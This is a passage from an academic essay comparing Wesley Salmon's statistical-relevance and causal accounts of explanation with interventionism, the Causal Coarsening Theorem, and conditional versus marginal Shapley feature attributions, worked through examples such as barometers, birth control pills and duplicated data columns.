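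Hitchcock then described a shadow that seemed to pass even Salmon's test. It moves across a metal plate with a uniform electric charge, so the area in shadow always contains the same amount of charge, and no exchange takes place. Salmon replied that when two carriers of a conserved quantity overlap, their amounts add up. If the shadowed area carried charge across the plate, the charge at each point would rise when the shadow arrived and fall when it left, and this doesn't happen.

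That answers the example, but Hitchcock also had a more general worry that the account is circular. A conserved quantity stays constant in a closed system, and a closed system has no causal interactions with anything else. We therefore seem to need the idea of a causal interaction to define the quantities that were supposed to define causal interaction. Hitchcock still thought the distinction between beams and spots was real. In his view, marks and conserved quantities are both good guides for recognising causal processes, but neither can be used to define causation in non-causal terms.

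### The chalked ball

Even a perfect definition of causal processes would not settle what an explanation should mention about them. Woodward used gases to raise this problem. Salmon thought that the motion of molecules explains why gases obey the ideal gas law, but nobody can trace every molecule and collision. Physicists instead make general assumptions about the distribution of the molecules' speeds and the forces between them, and leave out almost all of the causal history. Salmon's account includes no rule for deciding what to leave out.

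Hitchcock illustrated the difficulty with a single pool shot. The cue ball, the eight ball and a corner pocket lie in a straight line. A player puts blue chalk on the tip of her cue and strikes the cue ball, which knocks the eight ball into the pocket. The cue gives the cue ball momentum and leaves a blue spot on it.

To explain why the eight ball went in, Salmon would cite the cue striking the cue ball, the cue ball's movement, its collision with the eight ball and the eight ball's movement. This is all correct, but we also want to know that the cue ball's momentum mattered and the blue spot the cue left on it did not. Nothing in the account distinguishes the two, because the same interaction produced both and the same process carried both to the collision. Either would show that the moving ball is a causal process, so as marks they are "on a par".

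Considering only conserved quantities rules out blueness but does not single out linear momentum. The cue ball's angular momentum and electric charge are also conserved, yet according to Hitchcock, only its linear momentum is relevant to where the eight ball ended up.

The examples that Salmon and Kyburg had used against Hempel are therefore problems for the causal-mechanical account too. If the person who casts the dissolving spell touches the salt with a wand, the wand and the salt interact causally. John Jones's body interacts with the birth control pills he swallows. A barometer's needle disturbs the air slightly as it falls, and this disturbance may well reach the place where the storm is forming. The barometer is a poor explanation of the storm because it makes no difference to whether the storm happens, and tracing causal processes and interactions doesn't show which features make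 a difference. The SR model had easily excluded the spell and the pills, because neither changes the probability of the outcome.

Salmon accepted the criticism. He compared his account to a plan of a telephone network, which shows the lines and connections but not the messages. When a baseball breaks a window, air molecules and the players' shouts also strike the glass. We discount these on the basis of frequencies, because windows very seldom break when only air and shouts reach them.

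He still thought the plan was useful for ruling out factors that were not in the right place at the right time. If a stray bullet shatters the window just before the ball arrives, the ball never touches the glass and has no part in the explanation, however often such balls break windows. The plan also rules out the executive's early bus, since no causal process runs from her catching it to the coffee being made.

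### What Salmon abandoned

Commentators disagree about how much of the SR model Salmon had given up by 1984. Fetzer reviewed Salmon's 1984 book in *Wesley Salmon's Scientific Explanation and the Causal Structure of the World* (1987) and concluded that Salmon had "actually abandoned" the model rather than merely refining it. Woodward read the book as describing explanation in two stages. We first collect the facts about statistical relevance, much as before, and then give a causal account of why they hold. Woodward pointed out that Salmon still required objectively homogeneous cells and still thought we can explain the decay of a single atom even if it was very improbable.

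The disagreement is partly about the word "abandon". In 1971 Salmon held that the right partition, with its probabilities, was enough to explain an event. He withdrew that claim in 1978 and never returned to it, but he continued to hold that an explanation needs such a partition. Fetzer is therefore right if the SR model is a theory of what suffices for an explanation, and Woodward is right that the model's requirements remained part of Salmon's theory.

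It is harder to determine what the statistical facts contributed in 1984. Hitchcock found two answers in the book. In some passages, statistical relevance is something that causes must explain. In others, it is only evidence for the causes, which do all the explaining. Campaner (2013), in *Mechanistic and Neo-mechanistic Accounts of Causation*, treats the statistical and causal levels as equally crucial even in the theory of the 1980s. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Salmon describes the statistical level of that period as ancillary. Salmon's own recollection supports the encyclopedia's reading. In his reply to Hitchcock, he wrote that he had stressed that statistical relevance explains nothing without connecting causal processes, "to the virtual neglect" of the converse. He now thought this had been a mistake and concluded that "both are indispensable."

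This combined view handles the chalked ball, since the blue spot makes no difference to the probability that the eight ball goes in. But if the player chalks her cue only before shots she takes particular care over, shots that leave a blue spot will succeed more often than others. The spot is then statistically relevant, and it travels along a process that leads to the eight ball, so it meets both of Salmon's requirements. He could correctly reply that the ball's exact speed and direction screen off the spot, but that doesn't help someone who has recorded only the chalk and the results, just as the barometer looked like a cause when nobody had measured the pressure.

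The combined view also doesn't settle the direction of explanation. In the theatre company example, the cancelled performance is statistically relevant to the actors' illness, and causal processes connect the two, such as a telephone call from a sickbed to the theatre. Dowe had noticed that Salmon's definition of transmission "from A to B" assumed a direction, and in 1997 Salmon changed it to "between A and B". Salmon hoped to explain the direction of time by causation, so he could not define a cause as the earlier event. He left direction to a separate treatment based on conjunctive forks or on physical asymmetries such as the increase of entropy. His rule about earlier events still excludes the cancellation, but it assumes a direction of time that his theory of processes does not supply.

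### Explanation by intervention

James Woodward had argued since 1979 that an explanation should answer "what-if-things-had-been-different" questions. Woodward and Hitchcock later developed this idea into the interventionist account. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* (2023) states it, C causes E if and only if some possible intervention on C would change E or the probability distribution of E. As in a good experiment, the intervention can change E only through C.

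This gives the right answer about the cue ball. If we wipe off the blue spot before the collision, the eight ball still goes in, even if the player chalks her cue only before careful shots. If we change the cue ball's momentum enough, the eight ball stays on the table. It also gives the right answer about the storm, because setting the air pressure changes the probability of a storm and setting the barometer reading does not. John Jones would not become pregnant if he stopped taking the pills, so the pills do not explain why he isn't pregnant.

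A full explanation on this account has a causal generalisation, the actual conditions, and enough information to work out how the outcome would change if the conditions did. The encyclopedia's example is the electric field around a long, straight, uniformly charged wire. At a distance r from the wire, the strength of the field is

E = λ / (2πε₀r),

where λ is the charge per unit of length and ε₀ is a constant of nature. We can derive this formula from Coulomb's law and the shape and charge of the wire. By the same method, we can work out the field if the wire had more charge or if somebody bent it into a loop. The wire's colour doesn't belong in the explanation, because changing it would leave the field as it is.

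Causal generalisations also differ in what interventionists call invariance, the range of changes under which they still hold. According to Hooke's law, a spring pulls back with a force proportional to how far we stretch it. The law no longer holds if we stretch the spring too far. Newton's law of gravitation remains accurate over a much wider range of masses and distances.

The main drawback of interventionism is that it doesn't explain causation in non-causal terms. To know that a change to C is a proper intervention, we have to know that it affects E only through C, which is itself a causal fact. This would have disappointed Salmon, who still hoped in 1997 for a definition of causation that would answer Hume. It matters less to someone who wants to know which of many causal facts to mention.

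Salmon came close to the interventionist view. Campaner argues that Salmon's experimental tests of what would have happened anticipated an important part of later work on mechanisms. But in 1997 Salmon tried to recover claims about what would have happened from statistics. He wrote that if P(B | A and C) differs from P(B | A and not-C), we can say of a case without C that the probability of B would have been different if C had been present. This is wrong for the barometer, since pushing the needle down would not make a storm more likely. Salmon added that we must ask whether the class is homogeneous, but this brings back the problem of unmeasured common causes.

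Michael Strevens's "kairetic" account keeps more of Salmon's approach. Strevens starts with all the physical influences on an event and removes each detail that we don't need to derive the event from its causes. The exact path of a rock may affect how a window shatters, but usually not whether it shatters, so an explanation of why it broke can leave the path out. The blue spot would drop out in the same way. This solves the relevance problem without defining relevance by statistics or interventions. One difficulty is that a rock and a sonic boom can both break a window, and Strevens doesn't want a single explanation to cover both. He therefore requires the physical processes behind an explanation to be sufficiently alike, but critics doubt that physics supplies an objective standard of likeness.

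### Grouping cases by what an intervention would do

Interventionism has an exact counterpart to Salmon's partition. Suppose X describes a case and Y is the outcome. Salmon's partition puts two descriptions, x and x′, in the same cell when

P(Y | X = x) = P(Y | X = x′).

The causal partition puts them in the same cell when

P(Y | do(X = x)) = P(Y | do(X = x′)).

In *Visual Causal Feature Learning*, Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt (2014) worked out the relation between the two. They drew on Shalizi and Crutchfield, whose partition is the same as Salmon's, and called it the observational partition. They asked which features of an image cause some behaviour. An image can contain millions of pixels, so researchers must find the relevant features before they can ask which of them are causes.

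In their main example, two hidden coin tosses determine what an image contains. If the first coin lands heads, the image has a vertical bar, and if the second lands heads, it has a horizontal bar. The behaviour is more likely when the image has a horizontal bar, and also when the first coin lands heads, whatever the image contains. The vertical bar is therefore a symptom, like the barometer reading. If the four kinds of image have four different probabilities, Salmon's partition has four cells. The causal partition has only two, one for images with a horizontal bar and one for images without, because drawing a vertical bar on an image doesn't change how the first coin landed.

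In the storm example, if X records only the barometer reading, Salmon's partition has two cells, with storm probabilities of 0.74 and 0.26, while the causal partition has one cell, with a probability of 0.50. Adding the second barometer gives Salmon's partition a third cell and leaves the causal partition unchanged. If X also includes the pressure, both partitions divide days only by pressure.

In each of these cases, we can form the causal partition by merging whole cells of Salmon's partition, or by leaving them as they are. Chalupka and colleagues proved that this is almost always so, and they called the result the Causal Coarsening Theorem. To see why it holds, let H be an unmeasured common cause of X and Y, with possible values h. Then

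P(Y | X = x) = Σₕ P(Y | x, h) × P(h | x)
P(Y | do(X = x)) = Σₕ P(Y | x, h) × P(h).

The only difference is in the last factor. We use P(h | x) when we observe x, because the observation is evidence about the common cause, and P(h) when we set x ourselves, because then we learn nothing about it. If two descriptions have the same effect on Y but are evidence for different values of H, Salmon's partition separates them and the causal partition does not. The reverse happens only if two descriptions with different effects give the same observed probability of Y, which requires the evidence they provide about H to cancel the difference in their effects exactly.

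In an invented example, half of all patients are robust and half are frail. A drug raises the chance of recovery from 80 to 90 per cent in robust patients and from 40 to 50 per cent in frail ones. Doctors prefer to give it to frail patients, and we have no record of who was frail.

| Robust patients given the drug | Frail patients given the drug | Recovery observed with the drug | Recovery observed without it | Recovery if everybody took it | Recovery if nobody did |
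|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 70% | 62% | 68% | 70% | 60% |
| 37.5% | 62.5% | 65% | 65% | 70% | 60% |
| 40% | 60% | 66% | 64% | 70% | 60% |

The causal partition separates patients who take the drug from those who do not, because the drug always makes a difference of ten percentage points. Salmon's partition also separates them in the first and third rows, but in the second row it puts everybody in one cell, so the theorem fails. This failure requires an exact balance. If we plot the doctors' two prescribing rates on a square, the pairs that produce this balance lie on a curve, which has no area. The general proof similarly shows that the exceptions must satisfy a polynomial equation whose solutions have zero volume in the space of possible probabilities. Chalupka and colleagues noted the close connection with faithfulness, which also rules out exact cancellation.

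The theorem requires that the outcome come after X and that X contain no effects of the outcome. The theatre company example breaks the second condition if X records whether the company cancelled as well as whether the meal was spoiled. The two actors are never both ill on days when the play goes ahead, so Salmon's partition puts all those days in one cell, whatever the actors ate. The causal partition divides days by the meal and ignores the cancellation, so neither partition is a coarsening of the other. In *Causal Feature Learning in the Social Sciences*, Huang, Lu and Tolbert (2025) also require holding fixed how X depends on the common cause when determining which descriptions belong together. They extend the theorem to continuous outcomes by dividing them into intervals.

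When the theorem applies, we can divide the information in Salmon's partition into two parts. The first identifies the causal cell. The second, which Chalupka and colleagues called the spurious correlate, distinguishes the observational cells inside a causal cell. In the images, the first part is the horizontal bar and the second is the vertical bar. Together they form the smallest summary that contains everything in the image that helps to predict the behaviour.

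This gives the SR model a definite use as the first of two stages, much as in Woodward's reading of Salmon. Researchers can find the observational cells from ordinary data and then run one experiment in each cell, because all members of a cell should respond the same way. Chalupka and colleagues used this method to train a neural network to change the cause in images with bars. At first, nearly 40 per cent of its changes did not have the intended effect. After twenty rounds of further experiments, about 6 per cent failed, and the network had learned not to change the vertical bar. In *Multi-Level Cause-Effect Systems*, Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt (2015) extended the approach to cases where researchers have to discover the categories of effects as well as causes.

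The causal partition doesn't solve every problem with Salmon's partition. Huang and colleagues point out that if every description has a slightly different effect, each gets its own cell and the partition simplifies nothing. They therefore also consider partitions that group descriptions with only approximately the same effects. Salmon makes a similar compromise by allowing classes that are "more nearly homogeneous".

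Finding the right cells also doesn't guarantee the right probabilities. In the first row of the table, both partitions separate patients who take the drug from those who do not. But the observed recovery rates are 62 per cent with the drug and 68 per cent without it, whereas the rates under intervention are 70 and 60 per cent. Someone who relied on the observed rates would advise patients against a drug that helps them.

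## How conditional Shapley values divide credit

Salmon never tried to divide the credit for an event among the factors that explain it. If penicillin and a non-resistant strain both raised Jones's chance of recovery, Salmon's partition gives the probability of recovery for each combination of drug and strain, but not how much of the increase is due to the drug. In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley solved a similar problem, how to divide money among people who earn it together, and machine learning researchers later applied his solution to predictive models.

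### Shapley's formula and its axioms

Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, imagine a company whose profit depends on which employees come to work. Let N be the set of all n employees, and let v(S) be the profit when only the members of a group S come. The function v is the value function. To find one employee's share, suppose that the employees arrive one at a time in a random order, and that each arrival changes the profit by some amount. An employee's Shapley value is the average of that change over all possible orders:

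φⱼ = Σ_S [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S)].

The sum covers every group S that leaves out employee j, and |S| is the number of people in S. The first bracket is a weight, equal to the proportion of orders in which the members of S, and nobody else, arrive before j. The second is the change in profit when j joins S. With two employees, each arrives first in half of the orders, so both weights are 1/2. With three, the weight is 1/3 if j arrives first, 1/3 if j arrives last, and 1/6 for each of the two colleagues who could be the only one to arrive before j.

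Shapley proved that this is the only rule that satisfies four axioms:

> Efficiency: φ₁ + … + φₙ = v(N) − v(∅).
> Symmetry: if v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S ∪ {j}) for every S without i and j, then φᵢ = φⱼ.
> Dummy: if v(S ∪ {j}) = v(S) for every S, then φⱼ = 0.
> Linearity: φⱼ(v + w) = φⱼ(v) + φⱼ(w).

Efficiency means that the shares add up to the total the employees earn together. Symmetry gives equal shares to two employees who would add the same amount to every group, and the dummy axiom gives nothing to an employee who adds nothing to any group. Linearity means that if the company runs two businesses with the same staff, each person's share of the total profit is the sum of their shares in the two businesses. All four axioms are about v, not about anything v might depend on.

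### From games to predictive models

Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010), in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, treated a model's features as the players in a game. The total to divide among them is the difference between the model's output for one case and its expected output when no features are known. Earlier methods had changed one feature at a time, and Štrumbelj and Kononenko showed why this fails. Suppose a model outputs 1 if at least one of two inputs is 1, and both inputs are 1. Hiding either input alone doesn't change the output, because the other still guarantees a 1, so the earlier methods gave both inputs a contribution of zero. If we hide both and treat all four combinations of their values as equally likely, the expected output is 3/4. Revealing one input raises it by 1/4, and then revealing the other adds nothing. Averaging over the two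 orders gives each input a contribution of 1/8.

Most models cannot run with missing inputs, so we need a value function for incomplete sets of features. Let f be the model, x the case we want to explain, x_S the values of its known features, and X a case drawn at random. The two main value functions are:

> Conditional: v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]
> Marginal: v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)]

For the conditional version, we average the model's output over the cases that share x's values for the known features. For the marginal version, we take every case in the data, overwrite its known features with x's values, leave the other features unchanged, and average the outputs. Sarpong and Commey (2026) note in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that the two averages agree only when the features are independent. Many researchers call the marginal version "interventional" because overwriting a feature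 amounts to setting one of the model's inputs from outside. Chen and colleagues avoid the name because overwriting changes only the model's inputs, not the things they describe.

Researchers have often defined conditional Shapley values but calculated marginal ones. In 2010, Štrumbelj and Kononenko assumed that all combinations of feature values were equally likely. Their 2013 paper, *Explaining prediction models and individual predictions with feature contributions*, used the conditional definition but assumed independent features to make the calculation manageable. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced SHAP, which became the best-known method of this kind. They defined SHAP values by conditional expectations but suggested assuming independence to estimate them, which in practice gives marginal values.

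Usage is still divided. Olsen and Christensen (2026), in *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models*, describe the conditional version as standard, while *How important are the genes to explain the outcome* (2026), a study of gene data, compares the conditional and marginal versions. Much of the popular software works differently. For models made of decision trees, the SHAP library calculates marginal values if the user supplies background data. Otherwise it follows the branches of each tree and weights each branch by the number of training cases that went down it. The shapiq library uses the second method by default.

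Chen and colleagues classify the branch-following method as an estimate of conditional values, but it can be a poor one. Suppose a tree splits only on air pressure. When the pressure is unknown, the method follows both branches with the same weights whatever the barometer reads, so the barometer gets no credit. The true conditional value gives it considerable credit. Someone who reports only "SHAP values" therefore hasn't said which quantity they calculated.

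### Averages over reference classes

The cases that share the known features form a reference class, and the conditional v(S) is the model's average output in that class. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) describes the calculation this way. We start with all the training cases and go through the features in some order. At each step we delete the cases that don't match the one being explained on the next feature, and we credit that feature with the resulting change in the average output. We repeat this for every order and average each feature's credits. Salmon narrowed the class in the same way when he went from American men to 42-year-old steeplejacks with lung cancer.

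The connection is closer still if the model's outputs are the correct probabilities. Suppose that f(x) is the probability of an outcome B given all the features of x. Averaging f over the cases that share the features in S then gives P(B | A and x_S), where A is the class of all cases. So v(S) is one of the conditional probabilities that Salmon compared. If a feature C joins a set of known features D, the change in v is

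P(B | A and C and D) − P(B | A and D).

Salmon defines C as statistically relevant to B within the class "A and D" exactly when this difference is not zero. A conditional Shapley value is therefore a weighted average of such differences, one for each class we can form from the other known features.

Shapley's formula uses a reference class for every subset of the features, so n features give 2ⁿ classes. Salmon would have accepted very few of them, because he wanted a single homogeneous partition and most of these classes may be mixed. For example, a day with low pressure and a low barometer reading has two features and so four classes. In a record of 1,000 days, these are all 1,000 days, the 500 with low pressure, the 500 with a low reading, and the 450 with both. Salmon's explanation of a storm uses the 500 days with low pressure. He would have rejected the 500 days with a low reading, because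 the chance of a storm among them still depends on the pressure.

Using so many classes also brings back the conflict Salmon found in Reichenbach's advice, between narrow classes and reliable statistics. The two features in our example leave plenty of matching days. But 20 independent features that each divide the cases in half produce more than a million combinations, so a record of 1,000 other days would rarely contain one that matches ours on all 20. Exact measurements make matches even rarer. As Chen and colleagues point out, hardly anyone else in a dataset will be exactly 5.879 feet tall.

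We can run the model on the case itself for the full set of features, so we don't need statistics there. The subsets between the empty set and the full set are harder. Sundararajan and Najmi consider a case whose value on every feature is unique in the training data. Any single feature then narrows the class to that one case, so whichever feature comes first gets all the credit. Averaging over the orders gives every feature the same share, regardless of how the model uses it. They also trained a model on ten features of 442 diabetes patients and found that adding a tiny amount of noise to the data would make all ten attributions identical.

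One remedy is to count near matches as matches. Sundararajan and Najmi tried tolerances of 0.1 and 0.2 standard deviations, but found that the attributions depended on the tolerance and saw no clear way to choose it. This is Reichenbach's conflict again, since a larger tolerance gives us more cases but includes ones less like the case we want to explain.

Another remedy is regression, which can use all the cases, not only the matching ones. The conditional expectation is the prediction with the smallest mean squared error, so a good enough regression of the model's output on the features in S estimates v(S). The obstacle has been the number of regressions, since eight features have 254 subsets, not counting the empty set and the full set. Olsen and Christensen used TabPFN, a neural network that other researchers had pretrained on more than 100 million artificial datasets. It can make predictions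 from a new table without further training, and in most of Olsen and Christensen's tests it was more accurate than the existing methods.

In simulations by Olsen and Christensen, methods that assume a normal distribution did better on normal data but much worse on data from other distributions. A regression can produce an estimate for a class with almost no data only by assuming that the class resembles others in some way. Chen and colleagues add that the result is hard to check on real data, because nobody knows the true conditional expectations.

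### The forecast and its barometers

Suppose a computer that forecasts storms receives two inputs, the air pressure and a barometer reading, but its formula uses only the pressure. It outputs a storm probability of 0.8 when the pressure is low and 0.2 when it is not. These are the correct probabilities from the earlier example, and the average output is 0.5. When the pressure and the reading are both low, the output is 0.3 above average, and conditional Shapley values divide this difference between the two inputs.

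| Known features | Conditional value | Marginal value |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Low reading | 0.74 | 0.50 |
| Low pressure | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Low pressure and low reading | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The conditional value for a low reading is 0.74, which is also the frequency of storms on such days. If we learn the pressure first, it adds 0.30 and the reading then adds nothing. If we learn the reading first, it adds 0.24 and the pressure adds the remaining 0.06. The conditional Shapley values are therefore

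pressure: (0.30 + 0.06) / 2 = 0.18
barometer: (0.24 + 0) / 2 = 0.12.

In the marginal calculation, we combine a low barometer reading with pressures from all days, so we infer nothing about the pressure from the reading alone. The pressure adds 0.30 whether we include it first or second, so it gets all the credit.

The conditional shares change if the barometer is wrong. Suppose the pressure is low but the barometer doesn't show it. The forecast is still 0.80, since the formula doesn't use the reading. The average forecast on days without a low reading is 0.26, so learning the reading first lowers our expectation by 0.24, and learning the pressure then raises it by 0.54. The barometer now gets −0.12 and the pressure 0.42, which is more than the whole 0.30 difference between the forecast and the overall average. The marginal values remain 0 for the barometer and 0.30 for the pressure.

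Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, gives a formula that shows where the barometer's share comes from. Take a linear model f = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂, in which both features have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and let ρ be their correlation. The first feature's conditional Shapley value is

φ₁ = β₁x₁ + (ρ/2) × (β₂x₁ − β₁x₂).

If the model ignores the first feature, β₁ is 0, but φ₁ is still (ρ/2) × β₂x₁. We can write our forecast in this form by coding "low" as 1 and "not low" as −1 for both features. The forecast is then 0.5 + 0.3 × pressure, and the correlation between pressure and reading is 0.8. On a day with a low reading, the barometer's share is 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12, as before. This share would be 0 if the correlation were 0, and it would rise to 0.15, half of the credit, if the correlation were 1, even though the forecast doesn't use the reading.

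If we add a second barometer that is also right on 90 per cent of days, with errors independent of the first's, the forecast still uses only the pressure. When both readings are low, the average forecast is about 0.793. Learning the pressure adds 0.30 if it comes first, 0.06 if it comes after one barometer, and about 0.007 if it comes after both. Each position occurs in a third of the orders, so the pressure gets about 0.122. The barometers get about 0.089 each, or 0.178 together, which is more than the pressure. With nine such barometers, all reading low, the pressure's share would fall to about 0.037. Its marginal value would be 0.30 however many barometers we added.

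### What counts as a dummy

Conditional Shapley values can give credit to an input that the forecast ignores, although most people would expect it to get none and the dummy axiom seems to guarantee this. Sundararajan and Najmi trace the confusion to the two functions involved, the model f and the value function v. The barometer is a dummy for the model because changing it never changes f. To be a dummy for the conditional game, it would have to leave v unchanged whenever it is added to known features, but it raises v from 0.50 to 0.74 when we know nothing else.

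So conditional Shapley values satisfy Shapley's axiom but violate the axiom that Sundararajan and Najmi state for models. Rozenfeld, who opposes using conditional values for correlated features, agrees that there is no contradiction. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics, 2023) applies the stronger requirement to the choice of v, so that a feature f does not depend on must leave v unchanged, whatever else is known. The marginal value function meets this requirement, but the conditional one does not.

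Conditional Shapley values can give credit to features that a model does not use. Sundararajan and Najmi's diabetes model used only three of its ten features, but conditional values also gave credit to the other seven. Chen and colleagues describe a model that predicts mortality without using body mass index. Conditional values still gave the index high importance because it is correlated with features the model did use, such as arm circumference. An auditor checking whether a lender's model uses a forbidden feature could therefore wrongly conclude that it does. Chen and colleagues reply that this behaviour can be useful if the auditor wants to know whether the model relies on a protected characteristic indirectly, through features correlated with it.

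Sundararajan and Najmi also argue that conditional values violate linearity, but this argument is weaker because it depends on changing the set of features from one model to the next. Their example uses x = 5 and y = 5, values that almost never occur in the data. When each model is explained on its own, y gets a credit of 22.5 for the model y² and none for the model x, which doesn't have y as a feature. Linearity would then require y to get 22.5 for the combined model y² + x, but it gets 13.25. If we treat both x and y as features throughout, y gets 11.25 for y² and 2 for x, which add up to 13.25. The dummy problem remains, since x now gets 11.25 for y², a model that does not use it.

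Shapley's proof can't settle which version to use, because it takes v as given. *Null importance* (2026) points out that even the meaning of a zero depends on this choice. A feature can add nothing once all the others are available and still get credit for what it adds to smaller sets, as the barometer does. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) finds a similar problem when researchers use Shapley values to measure how much each feature reduces prediction error over a whole dataset. With a common value function for this purpose, a feature gets zero only if it is independent of both the outcome and all the other features, so the values are a poor guide for discarding irrelevant features.

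Marginal values have a different drawback. Overwriting some features but not others can produce impossible cases, such as Rozenfeld's example of a child under 16 with a driving licence. The model was not trained on such cases, yet its outputs for them affect the marginal values. Taufiq and colleagues describe how earlier researchers exploited this. They took models that relied entirely on sensitive features such as race, and changed the outputs only for unrealistic inputs. The models behaved as before on real people, but the sensitive features no longer got any credit. Conditional values resist this trick because they use only combinations of feature values that occur in reality.

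### The storm and the forecast

Part of the disagreement is about what we want to explain. On a stormy day with low pressure, we could ask why there was a storm or why the computer forecast one with probability 0.80. *Shapley Explanations* calls the answers world-level and model-level explanations, respectively, and observes that much of the literature on Shapley values assumes one without acknowledging the other.

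Suppose a second computer uses only the barometer, and forecasts a storm with probability 0.74 when the reading is low and 0.26 when it is not. If somebody pushes the needle down on a fine day, the forecast jumps from 0.26 to 0.74, but a storm becomes no more likely. The reading therefore explains the forecast but not the storm. Marginal values give the barometer all of the 0.24 by which the 0.74 forecast exceeds the average, which is correct as an account of the forecast. Conditional values give 0.144 to the barometer and 0.096 to the pressure, although this time the computer ignores the pressure.

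Michiels, De Vos and Suykens (2023), in *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value*, argue that different people need different explanations of the same model. They describe a risk score that uses only one of two correlated features. In a court, the score uses whether a convict has offended before but not the convict's race. The convict wants to know whether the score uses race, so the explanation should give race no credit. In a hospital, it uses high heart rate but not obesity. Michiels and colleagues think obesity should get some credit, because losing weight could lower the patient's heart rate and with it the predicted risk of a heart attack.

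They therefore divide each conditional Shapley value into a direct part, which comes from setting the feature in the model, and an indirect part, which comes from what the feature indicates about the others. For our first forecast, all of the barometer's 0.12 is indirect, and all of the pressure's 0.18 is direct. The user can see from this that the forecast ignores the barometer. But the direct parts add up to only 0.18, less than the 0.30 that the pressure contributes to the forecast.

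The hospital example also gives conditional values less support than it seems to. The reason for crediting obesity is that weight affects heart rate, but a correlation between the two doesn't establish this. If a heart condition instead raised patients' heart rates and made them gain weight by keeping them from exercising, the correlation and the conditional values could be the same, but losing weight might not reduce the risk. Michiels and colleagues agree that causal relations would be a more intuitive basis for attribution, but they use conditional values because the causal relations between features are often unknown.

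Rozenfeld argues that explaining a prediction means finding out what caused it, and so rejects conditional values altogether. Chen and colleagues recommend both versions for different purposes, marginal values for learning how a model uses its inputs and conditional values for learning what information its predictions depend on. On their view, the barometer's 0.12 describes how much its reading tells a person about the forecast. Someone who sees the low needle but not the computer's other input will raise their estimate of the forecast from 0.50 to 0.74, while someone who already knows the pressure will learn nothing from the needle. The barometer's share is the average of these two changes, 0.24 and 0.

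## Whether conditional Shapley values repeat the defects Salmon found

Salmon and his critics collected examples in which true statements about probabilities make bad explanations. If a model outputs correct probabilities, its conditional Shapley values are weighted averages of differences between conditional probabilities, so we can test them on the same examples. Except for those from published studies, all the models in this section output correct probabilities, so we can't blame their bad attributions on errors in the model.

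### Spells and pills

Suppose a model predicts whether a sample will dissolve in water from its chemical composition, and somebody casts dissolving spells on samples at random. The model ignores the spell, and the spell tells us nothing about the composition. So whatever set S of other features we already know,

E[f(X) | x_S and spell] = E[f(X) | x_S].

Every difference in Shapley's formula is then zero, so the spell gets no credit. Vitamin C also gets none if people take it regardless of their health. Salmon's first objection to Hempel therefore does not apply to conditional Shapley values.

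John Jones's birth control pills are more troublesome. In a hypothetical town with as many men as women, half of each sex take the pills. A woman's chance of becoming pregnant within the year is 2 per cent if she takes them and 22 per cent if she does not, so the average for the whole town is 6 per cent. The model correctly gives Jones a probability of 0. If we first learn that Jones is a man, our estimate falls by 0.06, and learning that he takes the pills changes nothing. If we first learn that he takes the pills, it falls by 0.05, and learning his sex removes the last 0.01. The pills' conditional Shapley value is the average of 0 and −0.05, or −0.025, so more than 40 per cent of the fall in a man's estimated chance of pregnancy is attributed to the pills.

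Marginal Shapley values are the same as the conditional ones here, because sex and pill-taking are independent in this town. The SR model gives a better answer. Its partition has three cells (men, women who take the pills and women who do not), and Jones belongs to the first whether or not he takes the pills. Shalizi notes that on Salmon's account a variable can be irrelevant only for certain values of the other variables, and gives men on the pill as an example.

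One could reply that the attribution should compare Jones with other men, not with the whole town. The average prediction for men is already 0, so there would be no credit to divide. This reply fits Salmon's view that a request for an explanation supplies the class we start from. But it requires us to recognize that men are the right class before we calculate anything, whereas we would find the division between men and women by constructing Salmon's partition for the whole town.

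### A barometer that we cannot drop

Under Salmon's screening-off rule, we drop the barometer once we know the air pressure. The forecasting computer follows this rule by using only the pressure, yet the barometer gets a conditional value of 0.12 out of 0.30. Adding features would not fix this, because however many there are, the barometer reading comes before the pressure in exactly half of the orders that Shapley's formula averages. In those orders, we have to calculate the barometer's contribution as though nobody had measured the pressure. The same thing happens to vitamin C in the invented case where robust people are more likely to take it. A model that uses only robustness predicts recovery for a robust patient with probability 0.95, which is 0.10 above average, and vitamin C gets 0.03 of that 0.10.

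So on the example that Salmon was proudest of handling, conditional Shapley values do worse than his model did. They are also sensitive to something that leaves his partition untouched. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, considered a dataset in which one column is an exact copy of another. Suppose a clerk enters each barometer reading twice. On a day when the pressure and the reading are both low, the shares change as follows:

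| Columns in the data | Pressure | Barometer, all columns together |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure and reading | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| Pressure, reading and copy | 0.14 | 0.16 |

Each of the barometer's two columns gets 0.08, so the barometer now has more total credit than the pressure, even though the copy adds no information about the storm or the forecast. Kumar and colleagues point out that two auditors of the same model could therefore compute different figures for a sensitive feature if only one of them also listed a second feature that matches it perfectly.

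Something similar happens with real data and imperfect correlation. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) trained a linear model on 25,535 people to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. When they also calculated a conditional Shapley value for body mass index, which the model did not use, the values of the other features became smaller.

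### Causes, effects and missing measurements

Conditional Shapley values depend only on the model's formula and the joint distribution of the features, so two causal graphs that imply the same distribution give the same attributions. If barometers controlled the air pressure and the distribution were unchanged, a low reading would cause storms, but the barometer would still get 0.12. Rozenfeld showed that with two features, the conditional values are a compromise between the values for the two causal directions. The barometer's 0.12 is the average of 0, its credit if the pressure moves the needle, and 0.24, its credit if the needle moves the pressure.

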